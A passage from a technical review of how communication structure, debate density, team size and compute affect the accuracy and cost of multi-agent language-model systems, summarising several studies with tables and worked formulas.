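| Hard reasoning | Fully connected, chain | Tree | 5.8 points |
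| Consensus | Fully connected | All sparser graphs | Success or failure |
| Leader election, large teams | Delaunay | All others that ran | Success or failure |
| Coloring, 100 agents | Small-world, hierarchy | Delaunay | 17 points |
| Vertex cover, 100 agents | Scale-free | Hierarchy | 13 points |
| Research proposals | Fully connected, star close | Tree | Order only |
| MA-Crafter | Independent (4 of 6 teams), star (2 of 6) | Chain (6 of 6) | 1.7 to 20 times |
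| CUBE | No regular winner | No regular loser | 0 to 5 points, on scores up to 6 |

No complete ranking repeats from one study to another. Fully connected teams tend to beat trees, which is the closest the results come to a pattern. Both structures ran on nine tasks, including matching. The fully connected graph did better on six, the tree did better on matching and (by a single run) on arithmetic, and both failed to elect a leader in large teams. The chain's rank varies even among the question-answering benchmarks, and it comes last throughout MA-Crafter.

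Even the advantage of fully connected teams over trees is hard to attribute to the graph alone. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, only the fully connected structure has every agent answer twice. The plurality vote also puts the tree at a disadvantage there, because the tree's best-informed agent has only one vote. Zhu and colleagues' tree has extra layers of planners, which may cause problems that have little to do with which agents can communicate.

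### When the graph limits what is possible

The large gap on consensus and the small gaps on question answering have the same explanation. An agent can use only the information it starts with and the information that reaches it. If messages travel one channel per round, after *r* rounds an agent's output can depend only on agents at most *r* channels away. In a line of 16 agents, the two ends are 15 channels apart, so if the run stops after 10 rounds, neither end can have received any information from the other, however capable the model is.

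On a trivia question this hardly matters, because each agent has the whole question from the start. Cutting every channel in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* lowered the overall score only from 65.0% to 62.4%. Cutting every channel in a consensus task would leave agents to match each other by luck. If 16 agents chose at random between two values, they would all agree about once in 33,000 attempts. (Copies of one model might do better, because they may share a favorite value.)

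This limit cannot fully explain why sparse graphs failed in MAFBench. The researchers allowed 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the largest distance between any two agents. The line of 16 therefore had 31 rounds, enough for a message to go from one end to the other and back. On any connected graph, the agents could have agreed within *D* rounds if each had adopted the value of the lowest-numbered agent it had heard about and passed that on. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* attributes the failures to clusters of agents that cannot merge, but these clusters had enough rounds to merge. The agents did not find or follow a procedure for doing so.

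Agents in a fully connected graph don't need such a procedure to reach consensus, because they can all see every choice and join the majority. To elect a leader, however, they need a rule for treating one agent differently, since identical agents with the same view may all volunteer or all defer. This would explain why fully connected teams reached consensus at every size but could not elect a leader when they were larger.

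The label is therefore most predictive when the information is scattered and the agents have few rounds or no good way of relaying it. The graph also matters a great deal in MA-Crafter, where agents can do much of the work alone and every message uses up time, but the best graph there often has no channels.

### The case for studying structure

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research has concentrated on the agents and neglected how to connect them. They call for making structure a research priority and want systems that learn a suitable structure for each task, citing their figure of up to 10% variation between structures.

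The consensus and MA-Crafter results support them strongly, with gaps much larger than 10%. The question-answering results support them less strongly, with gaps below six points. Using the winning structure for each question-answering benchmark gives 963 correct results in 1,479 runs, compared with 961 for always using the fully connected structure. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from trying a better model, or from adding a vote if the system has none.

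Choosing a structure for each question might still be worthwhile. In 73.4% of the runs in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, at least one of the five structures gave the right answer, compared with 65.0% for the fully connected structure alone. The paper's selection method runs all five and keeps the answer that a trained model scores as most likely to be correct. This method is right 67.2% of the time. But five attempts with the same structure would also give different answers for a good selector to choose from. The paper does not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from varying the graph rather than from making five attempts.

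## Sparse and dense communication in debate

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A developer can change how many of these answers each agent reads while keeping the agents, the question and the final voting method the same. Debate is therefore convenient for testing whether the density of a communication graph affects accuracy.

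### How a debate works

Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and most later versions follow the same three steps:

1. Each agent answers alone. Copies of one model can give different answers because there is some randomness in how a model picks its words.
2. In each later round, every agent gets the question again, together with its neighbors' answers and reasoning from the previous round, and writes a new answer. All agents do this at the same time.
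3. After a fixed number of rounds, the team's answer is the one that most agents give.

The communication graph matters only in the second step, without which the method is a plain vote. With six agents, each agent reads five answers per round in a fully connected debate and two in a ring.

### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

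$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 = 0.837$$

so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the agents always make the same mistakes, they are all right or all wrong together, and the vote is right only 70% of the time.

Now suppose all five read each other's answers before they vote. If they all copy one agent chosen at random, they share all their errors and the vote's accuracy drops to 70%. If a correct argument convinces everyone who reads it, the team is right whenever at least one agent starts out right, which is 99.8% of the time. If a wrong argument convinces everyone, the team is right only when all five start out right, which is 16.8% of the time. The communication graph is the same in all three cases, so the number of channels alone does not determine whether discussion helps.

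Real agents often follow the majority. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran fully connected debates among ten copies of a small model. In five of six combinations of model and benchmark, agents adopted their peers' most common answer between 58% and 86% of the time. If the five agents in the example are fully connected and always adopt the majority answer, each agent's accuracy rises to 83.7%, but the vote's accuracy stays at 83.7%. In a ring, where each agent takes the majority of its own answer and its two neighbors', each agent's accuracy rises to 78.4%. The vote's accuracy is still 83.7%, so the extra channels in the fully connected debate improve the individual agents but not the team's answer.

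### Fewer channels at a lower cost

Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, measured density as the number of channels divided by the largest possible number:

$$D = \frac{2|E|}{n(n-1)}$$

Here |*E*| is the number of two-way channels and *n* the number of agents. The study compared four graphs of six agents in which every agent had the same number of neighbors. All four graphs started with the same first-round answers, so that a lucky start could not favor one. In the labeling tasks, the agents predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

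| Percent correct | 5 peers (*D* = 1) | 4 peers (0.8) | 3 peers (0.6) | 2 peers (0.4) | Tokens saved with 2 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 41.5% |
| School arithmetic, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 43.6% |
| Math with images, GPT-4o | 58.2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 33.1% |
| Helpfulness labels, GPT-3.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 50.0% |
| Helpfulness labels, Mistral 7B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 53.5% |
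| Harmlessness labels, GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 53.3% |
| Harmlessness labels, Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 52.2% |

The sparsest graph matched or beat the fully connected one in all seven rows while using a third to a half fewer tokens. The accuracy gains are less certain than the token savings because they average only one point and the GPT tests used 100 questions each. Accuracy also doesn't rise or fall steadily with density. Compared with the fully connected graph, agents with four peers did 0.5 points better on average, and agents with three peers did 0.6 points worse.

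To find out why teams with sparse graphs still perform well, Li and colleagues took three arithmetic questions and gave an agent between two and five made-up peer answers, varying how many were right. Reading more answers helped the agent on the easier questions, where most peers would be right, but misled it on the harder ones, where most would be wrong. This result is plausible, though it rests on only three questions. They also found that sparse teams took more rounds to agree, and that agents rarely change their answers once they all agree.

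In another test, one GPT-3.5 agent debated with five weaker Mistral agents in a graph with a single central agent. Accuracy averaged 67.0% with GPT-3.5 at the center and 65.8% with it at the edge. Moving that one agent made about as much difference as removing more than half the channels did in the main experiment.

### Following right and wrong answers through a graph

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much one agent's answer can change the outcome. They gave six GPT-3.5 agents different roles and had them answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For each communication graph, they collected 500 questions that the team got right and 500 that it got wrong.

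On the questions the team had got right, they forced one agent to give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's answer became wrong. On the others, they gave one agent the correct answer and checked whether the team's answer became right. They started from a fully connected graph and removed channels at random until only a chain remained, then did the reverse. For each graph and question they computed

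$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if forcing agent *i*'s answer changes whether the team is right and 0 otherwise, and *d*ᵢ is the number of channels that agent *i* has.

Wrong answers had the most effect in the fully connected graph and up to 19% less effect in the chain. Correct answers had 10.5% more effect in the fully connected graph than in the chain. The formula probably understates both differences, because its square root reduces the weight of well-connected agents. If every forced answer changed the outcome, a six-agent chain would score 0.80 and a fully connected graph 0.45.

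Dense graphs thus spread both good and bad answers. Accuracy was highest at intermediate densities, which Shen and colleagues explain as a balance between these two effects. The best density should depend on how often the agents are right. Shen and colleagues recommend giving accurate agents many channels and unreliable agents few, but a developer must know which agents are accurate to do this.

The rule often failed in their own later tests, which used GPT-4o on six benchmarks to compare a chain, a tree, a complete graph and a random graph of intermediate density. The random graph had the best average, at 85.3%, but it came first on only three benchmarks. The chain did best on school arithmetic, and the tree and the complete graph each did best on another set of arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues' results do not show a peak at intermediate density either.

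The same tests also included the original debate method, in which every agent reads every other agent. It beat all four graphs on every benchmark and averaged 87.5%, while the complete graph came last with 82.2%. Although both are as dense as their rules allow, the 5.3-point gap between them is larger than the gap between the complete and random graphs.

The order in which agents act may explain this. Shen and colleagues define a graph as having no loops, so each agent in their complete graph reads only the agents that act before it. Only the first agent answers without seeing another agent's answer, whereas every agent in the original debate does. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* calls the same arrangement a chain.

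### Debate without a gain in expected accuracy

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates among five agents with a plain vote on their first answers. They used seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and preference labeling. In the centralized version of debate, one agent combined the others' answers in each round.

| Average percent correct | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
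|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Fully connected debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Fully connected debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Centralized debate, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Centralized debate, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

Voting without debate had the highest average score for both models. Fully connected and sparse debates of the same length scored within about a point of each other, and longer debates usually scored lower.

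Results on some benchmarks differed greatly from the averages. On simple arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a plain vote, 84% after two rounds of sparse debate and 76% after two rounds of fully connected debate. Qwen's overall average was higher with voting than with two-round fully connected debate only because of this benchmark. On the other six, fully connected debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

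Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how an agent's beliefs change. An agent starts with some weight on each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Each answer it then reads adds one unit of weight to that answer. Suppose an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, from agents that are equally reliable. On average 3.5 of them are right, so its expected chance of being right afterward is

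$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7$$

A particular discussion can push the agent up to 80% or down to 47%, but the average stays at 70%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Reading three answers gives the same average, (7 + 2.1)/13 = 0.7, so in this model a denser graph gives each discussion more influence but doesn't improve average accuracy. The vote can still get worse, because the agents' errors are no longer independent. *PACE* (2026) proves a related result, that the accuracy of the agents' vote falls toward that of a single answer if they imitate each other.

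The proof assumes that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as reliable as its own, and that the agent counts them without judging the reasoning. It therefore does not cover agents that can recognize a correct argument. Choi and colleagues tested how much this ability could help by using the answer key to stop agents from changing a correct answer. Qwen's average after five fully connected rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the vote. In a test without the answer key, agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This raised the average for a two-round debate to 76.3%, still just below the plain vote.

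Debate also sometimes beat voting when the agents had different roles. When they played a doctor, a psychologist and other experts, fully connected debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. But on school arithmetic, a team with different roles scored 93.7% by voting, 89.0% after sparse debate and 80.3% after fully connected debate.

These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose debates beat a vote among separately generated answers by at least three points on both text-only math tasks. The prompts may partly explain the difference. According to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), earlier work found that debate does not reliably beat voting without careful tuning, and that results depend on how strongly the prompts push agents to agree.

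### When agreement is a problem

Agents have a reason to agree when a question has one right answer, but in brainstorming, agreement can mean that they have stopped looking for new ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of agents write research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For ten proposals, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they have nothing in common.

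In ordinary discussion, agents tended to settle early on similar ideas. Teams whose members first wrote alone started with more varied ideas. In teams that split into subgroups, ideas became more varied partway through, and members criticized each other more in the second half. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication speeds up convergence, but their experiment does not isolate density. When agents write alone first, the activation schedule changes because they read each other's ideas later, but the channels between them stay the same.

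Labels did not predict variety well in this study. Teams led by a senior expert produced proposals about as varied as those of teams with no roles or hierarchy. "Vertical" teams, which were also hierarchical but mixed senior and junior researchers, produced more varied proposals. The most varied proposals came from teams of junior researchers without a leader (Vendi score 8.1), and the least varied came from teams of experts in different fields (4.7). In a flat team, though, senior roles led to more variety than junior roles.

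The experts' proposals also scored higher, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9 for the junior teams, although the judge was a language model. The study may still be compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that fully connected teams wrote the best research proposals, because that finding is about quality, and a team can write good proposals that closely resemble each other.

The effect also varied with the model. Splitting agents into subgroups seemed to reduce the variety of ideas from o1-mini, a reasoning model, but the agents' roles also differed between those tests. GPT-5.1 agents produced a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to tasks such as mathematics, where ideas should converge.

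### Where dense graphs win

Dense communication had its clearest win in 2026 on the consensus task in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, where every agent needs information from all the others. Ordinary exam questions don't require this exchange. *PACE* shows formally that if all agents receive the same prompt, their messages cannot contain any information about the answer that each agent did not already have. Discussion can then help only by getting agents to reason better from the information they have.

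When information is scattered among agents, however, a dense graph is not enough, because each agent still has to mention what it knows. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* cites HiddenBench, a test that gives each agent different facts. Across 15 models, groups answered 30.1% of the questions correctly, while a single agent with all the facts answered 80.7% correctly. In a *PACE* experiment, the answer depended on criteria known only to individual agents, and the agents disclosed all the criteria in only 6% of cases.

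In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2026), fully connected teams also did better on some ordinary benchmarks than layered teams, in which agents pass their work from one layer to the next. All agents ran on Qwen3-4B.

| Score | Layered | Fully connected | Layered, with steering | Fully connected, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
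| HotpotQA | 72.8 | 67.9 | 81.5 | 80.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 69.7 | 73.8 | 85.1 | 80.9 |
| MuSiQue | 38.3 | 31.7 | 41.2 | 39.8 |
| MATH-500 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.0 | 61.0 | 70.2 | 69.4 |

The two benchmarks on which the fully connected team wins have no obvious feature in common. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA both contain questions that require facts from several documents, yet the ranking differs between them. The last two columns add a technique that makes the model attend more to relevant sentences in the conversation without deleting the rest. With it, the gap shrinks to 1.4 points or less on four benchmarks and reverses on the fifth. Much of the effect of density here may therefore come from how well a small model handles a long conversation, and a model that handles long text better might show a different pattern.

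### Density against labels

The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes a trade-off in which adding communication channels improves information sharing and robustness but reduces efficiency. If this trade-off were dependable, channel density would help predict a system's robustness and efficiency. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested it by having each of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents read the output of two, four or nine randomly chosen peers per round.

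| | 2 peers | 4 peers | 9 peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard arithmetic | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, hard exam questions | 60.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Agreement, hard arithmetic | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| Agreement, hard exam questions | 81.6% | 85.4% | 90.1% |
| Tokens per problem, hard arithmetic | 8,251 | 11,134 | 18,240 |
| Tokens per problem, hard exam questions | 7,854 | 10,316 | 17,401 |

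Density predicts token use very well, with each additional peer adding roughly 1,200 to 1,400 tokens per problem. It also predicts agreement, but it barely predicts accuracy. On the exam questions, at least one agent still had the right answer at the end in 83% of cases with two peers and 74% with nine. The right answers that sparse teams kept were often in the minority, so the vote was no more accurate.

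Rearranging channels without changing their number makes little difference to accuracy in this kind of debate. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight agents two peers and compared a fixed ring, a ring with changing shortcuts, fresh random peers in every round, and several methods that adjust or learn the connections. After 14 rounds, average accuracy over five benchmarks ranged only from 75.7% to 77.1%. The number of rounds affected token use far more than the choice of peers did. Stopping the random version after the third round used 78% fewer tokens and gave 77.3% accuracy.

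In all of these arrangements, every agent read the same number of peers. Density is less informative when one agent has a special position. Chains, stars and trees of *n* agents all have a density of 2/*n*, so density cannot distinguish them. It also changes with team size: a star's density is 0.5 with four agents and 0.05 with 40. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, centralized debates scored about 5 to 11 points lower than sparse ones of the same length. A developer could have seen this risk from the label "centralized" but not from the density, although part of the gap may come from letting one agent combine the answers.

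Density is therefore a better predictor than an organizational label of how much a debate will cost and how much its agents will agree, although a label can indicate who controls the answer. Neither is much use for predicting accuracy on questions that every agent can see in full. Li and colleagues' small test suggests that the share of agents that are right before the discussion starts is a more promising predictor. A developer can estimate this share before choosing a graph by running only the first round on a sample of questions with known answers.

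## Adding agents under different structures

Most of the experiments described so far kept the number of agents fixed and changed the connections between them. A developer who has chosen a structure still has to decide how many agents to use, and a structure that works well with four agents may not work as well with forty.

### What each new agent costs

A chain or star of 16 agents has 15 channels, and a fully connected team of 16 has 120. Doubling the number of agents to 32 raises these counts to 31 and 496.

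The total number of channels affects the cost, but each agent's context length depends on how much that agent reads. Adding agents increases that amount for every agent in a fully connected group and for the center of a star, but not for a star's outer agents or for agents in a chain that each read only their immediate predecessor.

A fixed budget makes this worse, because each new agent also takes a share of it. Suppose a team has 24,000 tokens to spend in a round, divides them equally among its agents, and writes 100-token messages.

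| Agents | Each agent's share | Left after reading, chain | Left after reading, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,000 | 5,900 | 5,700 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,300 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 0 |

If a fully connected team of *n* agents splits a budget of *B* tokens equally and each message takes *m* tokens, each agent has *B*/*n* − *m*(*n* − 1) tokens left for reasoning. With 16 agents, none are left. The central agent in a 16-agent star also has none left unless the developer gives it a larger share of the budget.

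### A proposed scaling law

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) claims that quality grows in a regular way with the number of agents. Its system, MacNet, uses directed acyclic graphs, in which messages travel one way along each edge and never return to an agent they have passed. An agent at each node produces work, such as an answer or a program, and a critic agent on each edge reviews that work and tells the next node's agent how to improve it. Only the revised work moves on, without the conversation behind it, so by the paper's calculation the busiest agent's context in a fully connected graph grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*².

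Qian and colleagues ran MacNet on GPT-3.5 and doubled the number of nodes repeatedly, from 1 to 64. They measured quality as the average score on four benchmarks, which covered exam questions, short programs, whole software projects and writing sentences from given concepts. Quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off, and they described this with a logistic curve:

$$f(n) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log n - \alpha)}} + \delta$$

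Here *δ* is the curve's starting level, *γ* is the total gain, *α* is the logarithm of the size at which a team has half the gain, and *β* sets the steepness of the rise. If the halfway point were 8 nodes and *β* were 2, a team would have 20% of the gain at 4 nodes, 80% at 16 and 98% at 64. Qian and colleagues suggest about 16 nodes as a reasonable size.

Seven team sizes are not much evidence for a curve with four adjustable parameters. A rising logistic curve never falls, so fitting one cannot reveal a peak. Each structure has its own four parameters, so a developer who knows that a system is a star cannot predict where its curve levels off until someone has measured how stars perform at different team sizes.

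The paper's count of more than a thousand agents includes the critics, one for each edge. A fully connected graph of 64 nodes has 2,016 edges and therefore 2,080 agents, while a chain of 64 nodes has 127 agents. Comparing the two structures at 64 nodes therefore gives the fully connected graph about 16 times as many agents.

Qian and colleagues suggest that performance grows partly because larger networks, with their extra critics, raise rarer points. If each critic had an independent 1% chance of noticing some unusual bug, the 15 critics in a 16-node chain would catch it 14% of the time, and the 120 in a fully connected graph would catch it 70% of the time. If this explanation is right, performance should level off at fewer nodes in dense graphs, and the number of critics would predict it better than the structure's label. Some of the gain may also come from longer outputs. Output length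 increased 7.5-fold between 1 and 16 nodes, and they acknowledge that longer outputs do better on some of their measures.

The other well-known result is that irregular graphs beat regular ones. It comes from teams of about four nodes.

| Score out of 100 | Chain | Star | Tree | Layered | Fully connected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 66.3 | 44.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
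| Short programs | 37.2 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Software projects | 80.6 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Sentence writing | 59.0 | 73.8 | 77.2 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| Average | 60.8 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 63.2 | 65.2 |

The random graph has the best average but comes first on only one benchmark. Qian and colleagues made random graphs by deleting edges from a fully connected one, and suggest that these graphs do well because shortcuts bring distant agents closer together. A four-node graph has hardly any distant agents, and a random graph of that size may be a chain or a star.

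They also reversed the arrows in some graphs. Graphs that spread work outward from one agent did substantially better than graphs that gathered it into one, even though reversing a star's arrows doesn't change its label or its number of channels.

### Another sequence, another curve

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight agents that also spoke in a fixed order, but each agent read all earlier messages. After three rounds, the first agent wrote the final answer. Eight agents produced 24 messages, and the last speaker had read 23 of them. Going from four agents to eight raised the number of messages read during the discussion, summed over all turns, from 66 to 276.

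As these teams grew, accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall with models of about 70 billion parameters, and it fell with models a tenth of that size. The team size at which accuracy peaked depended on the model and the subject. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on logical reasoning was 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one, but its accuracy in philosophy first fell and then recovered.

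Larger teams might do worse because they have more text to read, so Li, Gu and colleagues padded the conversation with neutral filler to give every team size the same amount. Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. They conclude that repetition and conflicting lines of reasoning cause the decline, and report the same tendency in a debate built with AutoGen.

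The exact peaks are less reliable than the large declines. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the three algebra figures represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Even if team size made no difference, the highest of the eight scores would fall between two and seven agents three times out of four. A loss of 27 points is 14 answers out of 51, which is harder to attribute to chance.

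This system and MacNet's chain are both sequential, yet one curve flattens and the other turns down. The models and tasks also differ, so passing on only the finished work may not be what prevents the decline. Either way, a developer who knew only that a system was a chain could not have predicted which curve it would follow.

### Groups of up to 100

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* tested tasks that one agent could do alone. *AgentsNet* used coordination puzzles that need a contribution from every agent. It tested ten models in groups of 4, 8 and 16, and scores generally fell as the groups grew. It then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in groups of 20 to 100. The model's success declined smoothly and was close to zero on all five puzzles by 100 agents.

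Much of that decline could come from the scoring, because *AgentsNet* counts a run as solved only if the whole network gets it right. If each agent independently did its part correctly 95% of the time, 4 agents would succeed in 81% of runs, 16 in 44% and 100 in 0.6%, even if no agent coordinated worse in a larger group. The transcripts also show real coordination problems. Some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbors.

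MAFBench, the test suite in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, uses the same puzzles as AgentsNet but appears to give partial credit on three of them, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. MAFBench's scores can still be used to compare graphs as the group grows from 50 to 100 agents.

| Score | Scale-free, 50 | Scale-free, 100 | Hierarchy, 50 | Hierarchy, 100 |
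|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring | 96% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Matching | 68% | 68% | 80% | 66% |
| Vertex cover | 80% | 85% | 57% | 72% |

Doubling the number of agents made the hierarchy 14 points worse at matching and 15 points better at vertex cover. Each figure comes from a single run of one configuration, so some of this may be noise, but there is no sign that hierarchies scale in a consistent way across tasks.

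The graph was a much better guide to running time, because MAFBench sets the number of rounds for consensus by the largest distance between any two agents. A fully connected group always gets 3 rounds, while a scale-free graph gets 9 with 16 agents and 11 with 100. A line of 100 agents would need 199 rounds. The researchers excluded runs of more than 40 rounds, so they have no results for long lines.

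The number of channels predicted token use less well. Fully connected groups used about 24,000 tokens to reach consensus with 4 agents and 2.6 million with 100. With 25 times as many agents, token use grew 109-fold, while the number of channels grew 825-fold, from 6 to 4,950. Presumably much of what each agent reads and writes, such as its instructions, does not grow with the number of neighbors.

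### Team size when agents use tools

Kim and colleagues mainly compared structures on tasks such as web browsing and financial analysis, but they also ran a smaller experiment on team size, testing Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents. Both models improved at first. Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. Decentralized teams of Pro agents peaked at a smaller size, even though Pro was the stronger model on its own. In centralized teams, Flash's performance was more stable as the team grew, while Pro gained little beyond five agents.

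So the best size for a decentralized team depended on which model ran it, and the label "decentralized" alone doesn't determine that size. The experiment tested only two models from one company at five team sizes, so it cannot show that teams of stronger models generally perform best at smaller sizes.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of reasoning turns a team of *n* agents takes:

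$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

The paper predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with an observed 7.2 for a single agent. It argues that this puts a hard limit on team size, because under a fixed budget each agent has too little left to reason well once a team has more than three or four members.

The formula rests on very few team sizes. The main experiments used one agent, three agents, or three agents with an orchestrator, so the predictions for six and ten are extrapolations. Structure and size also changed together in those experiments:

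| Structure | Agents | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 3 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 3 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 3 + 1 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 3 + 1 | 44.3 |

The hybrid is a star whose outer agents can also exchange some messages directly. With three agents, the decentralized team took more than twice as many turns as the independent one, and a formula containing only *n* cannot express that difference. The steep exponent may partly reflect the move from simple structures to elaborate ones. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of computational demands, the number of model calls in every structure grows roughly in proportion to *n* if the number of rounds stays the same, which would mean an exponent near 1. The limit of three or four agents is also hard to reconcile with their finding that Flash kept improving up to seven.

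### Voting without communication

The simplest way to add agents is to have each one answer alone and then take a vote. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) argued for this method, and its title became shorthand for the view that larger teams are better. Voting avoids most of the overhead described above, since no agent reads another's messages and total computation grows only in proportion to *n*.

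Whether adding agents to a vote helps depends on the questions. In the earlier example of independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the team grows and is right 95% of the time with fifteen agents. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 35% with three agents to 21% with fifteen.

A benchmark usually contains both kinds. Suppose agents are right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half:

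| Agents voting | Easier half | Harder half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 21.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy rises and then falls even though the agents never communicate, so a peak does not prove that there is coordination overhead. Li, Gu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both attribute the peaks in their own results to such overhead.

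Measured gains from voting also vary widely. Qian and colleagues found that voting added only 0.9% and stopped helping at about eight agents. Voting in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* added 9.6 points, perhaps because the paper's mixed pool of agents shared fewer mistakes than copies of GPT-3.5 do.

### Shape, peak and cost

A team's organizational label does not predict how its accuracy changes as agents are added, or at what size accuracy peaks. The accuracy of sequential teams leveled off in one study and declined in another, and independent teams can do either depending on how hard the questions are. Consensus tasks are an exception. Fully connected groups reached agreement at every size from 4 to 100 agents, while larger groups on sparser graphs failed.

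Cost is easier to predict than accuracy if the developer also knows what each agent reads and how many rounds the team runs. At 50 agents, a chain that passes on the whole conversation costs far more than one that passes on only finished work. For accuracy, testing two or three team sizes with the intended model and tasks is safer than relying on a published optimum. The logistic curve and the turn formula both summarize results from teams already run, and neither has yet been shown to predict reliably how larger teams will perform.

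## What else changes when the structure changes

Two systems with different structure labels usually differ in other ways too. One may use more tokens, have better instructions, or let a different agent give the final answer. If a tree does better than a chain, any of these confounds could be the reason, and several of them affect accuracy more than the structure does.

### Compute

A fully connected debate uses more tokens than a sparse one, and both use far more than a single agent answering once. *PACE* gives a formula for converting a debate's cost into single answers. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads everyone else's latest answer, the debate costs as much as

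$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers, where *r* is the length of an answer divided by the length of the prompt and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and a prompt as long as the answer, *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 35. In a ring, the same agents have 10 one-way channels instead of 20, and the cost falls to 25 answers. Comparing these two debates therefore also means comparing two budgets.

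The choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a two-round debate beat a single agent by an average of 4.5 points but lost to a vote among the agents' first answers by about 3 points. *PACE* compiles similar comparisons from five published studies. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they did not beat a baseline that combined several answers. Most of the studies were skeptical of multi-agent systems, so the share of gains that disappear may be lower elsewhere.

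*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. The questions required combining several facts. The table shows averages over four models and two benchmarks.

| Percent correct | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
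|---|---|---|---|
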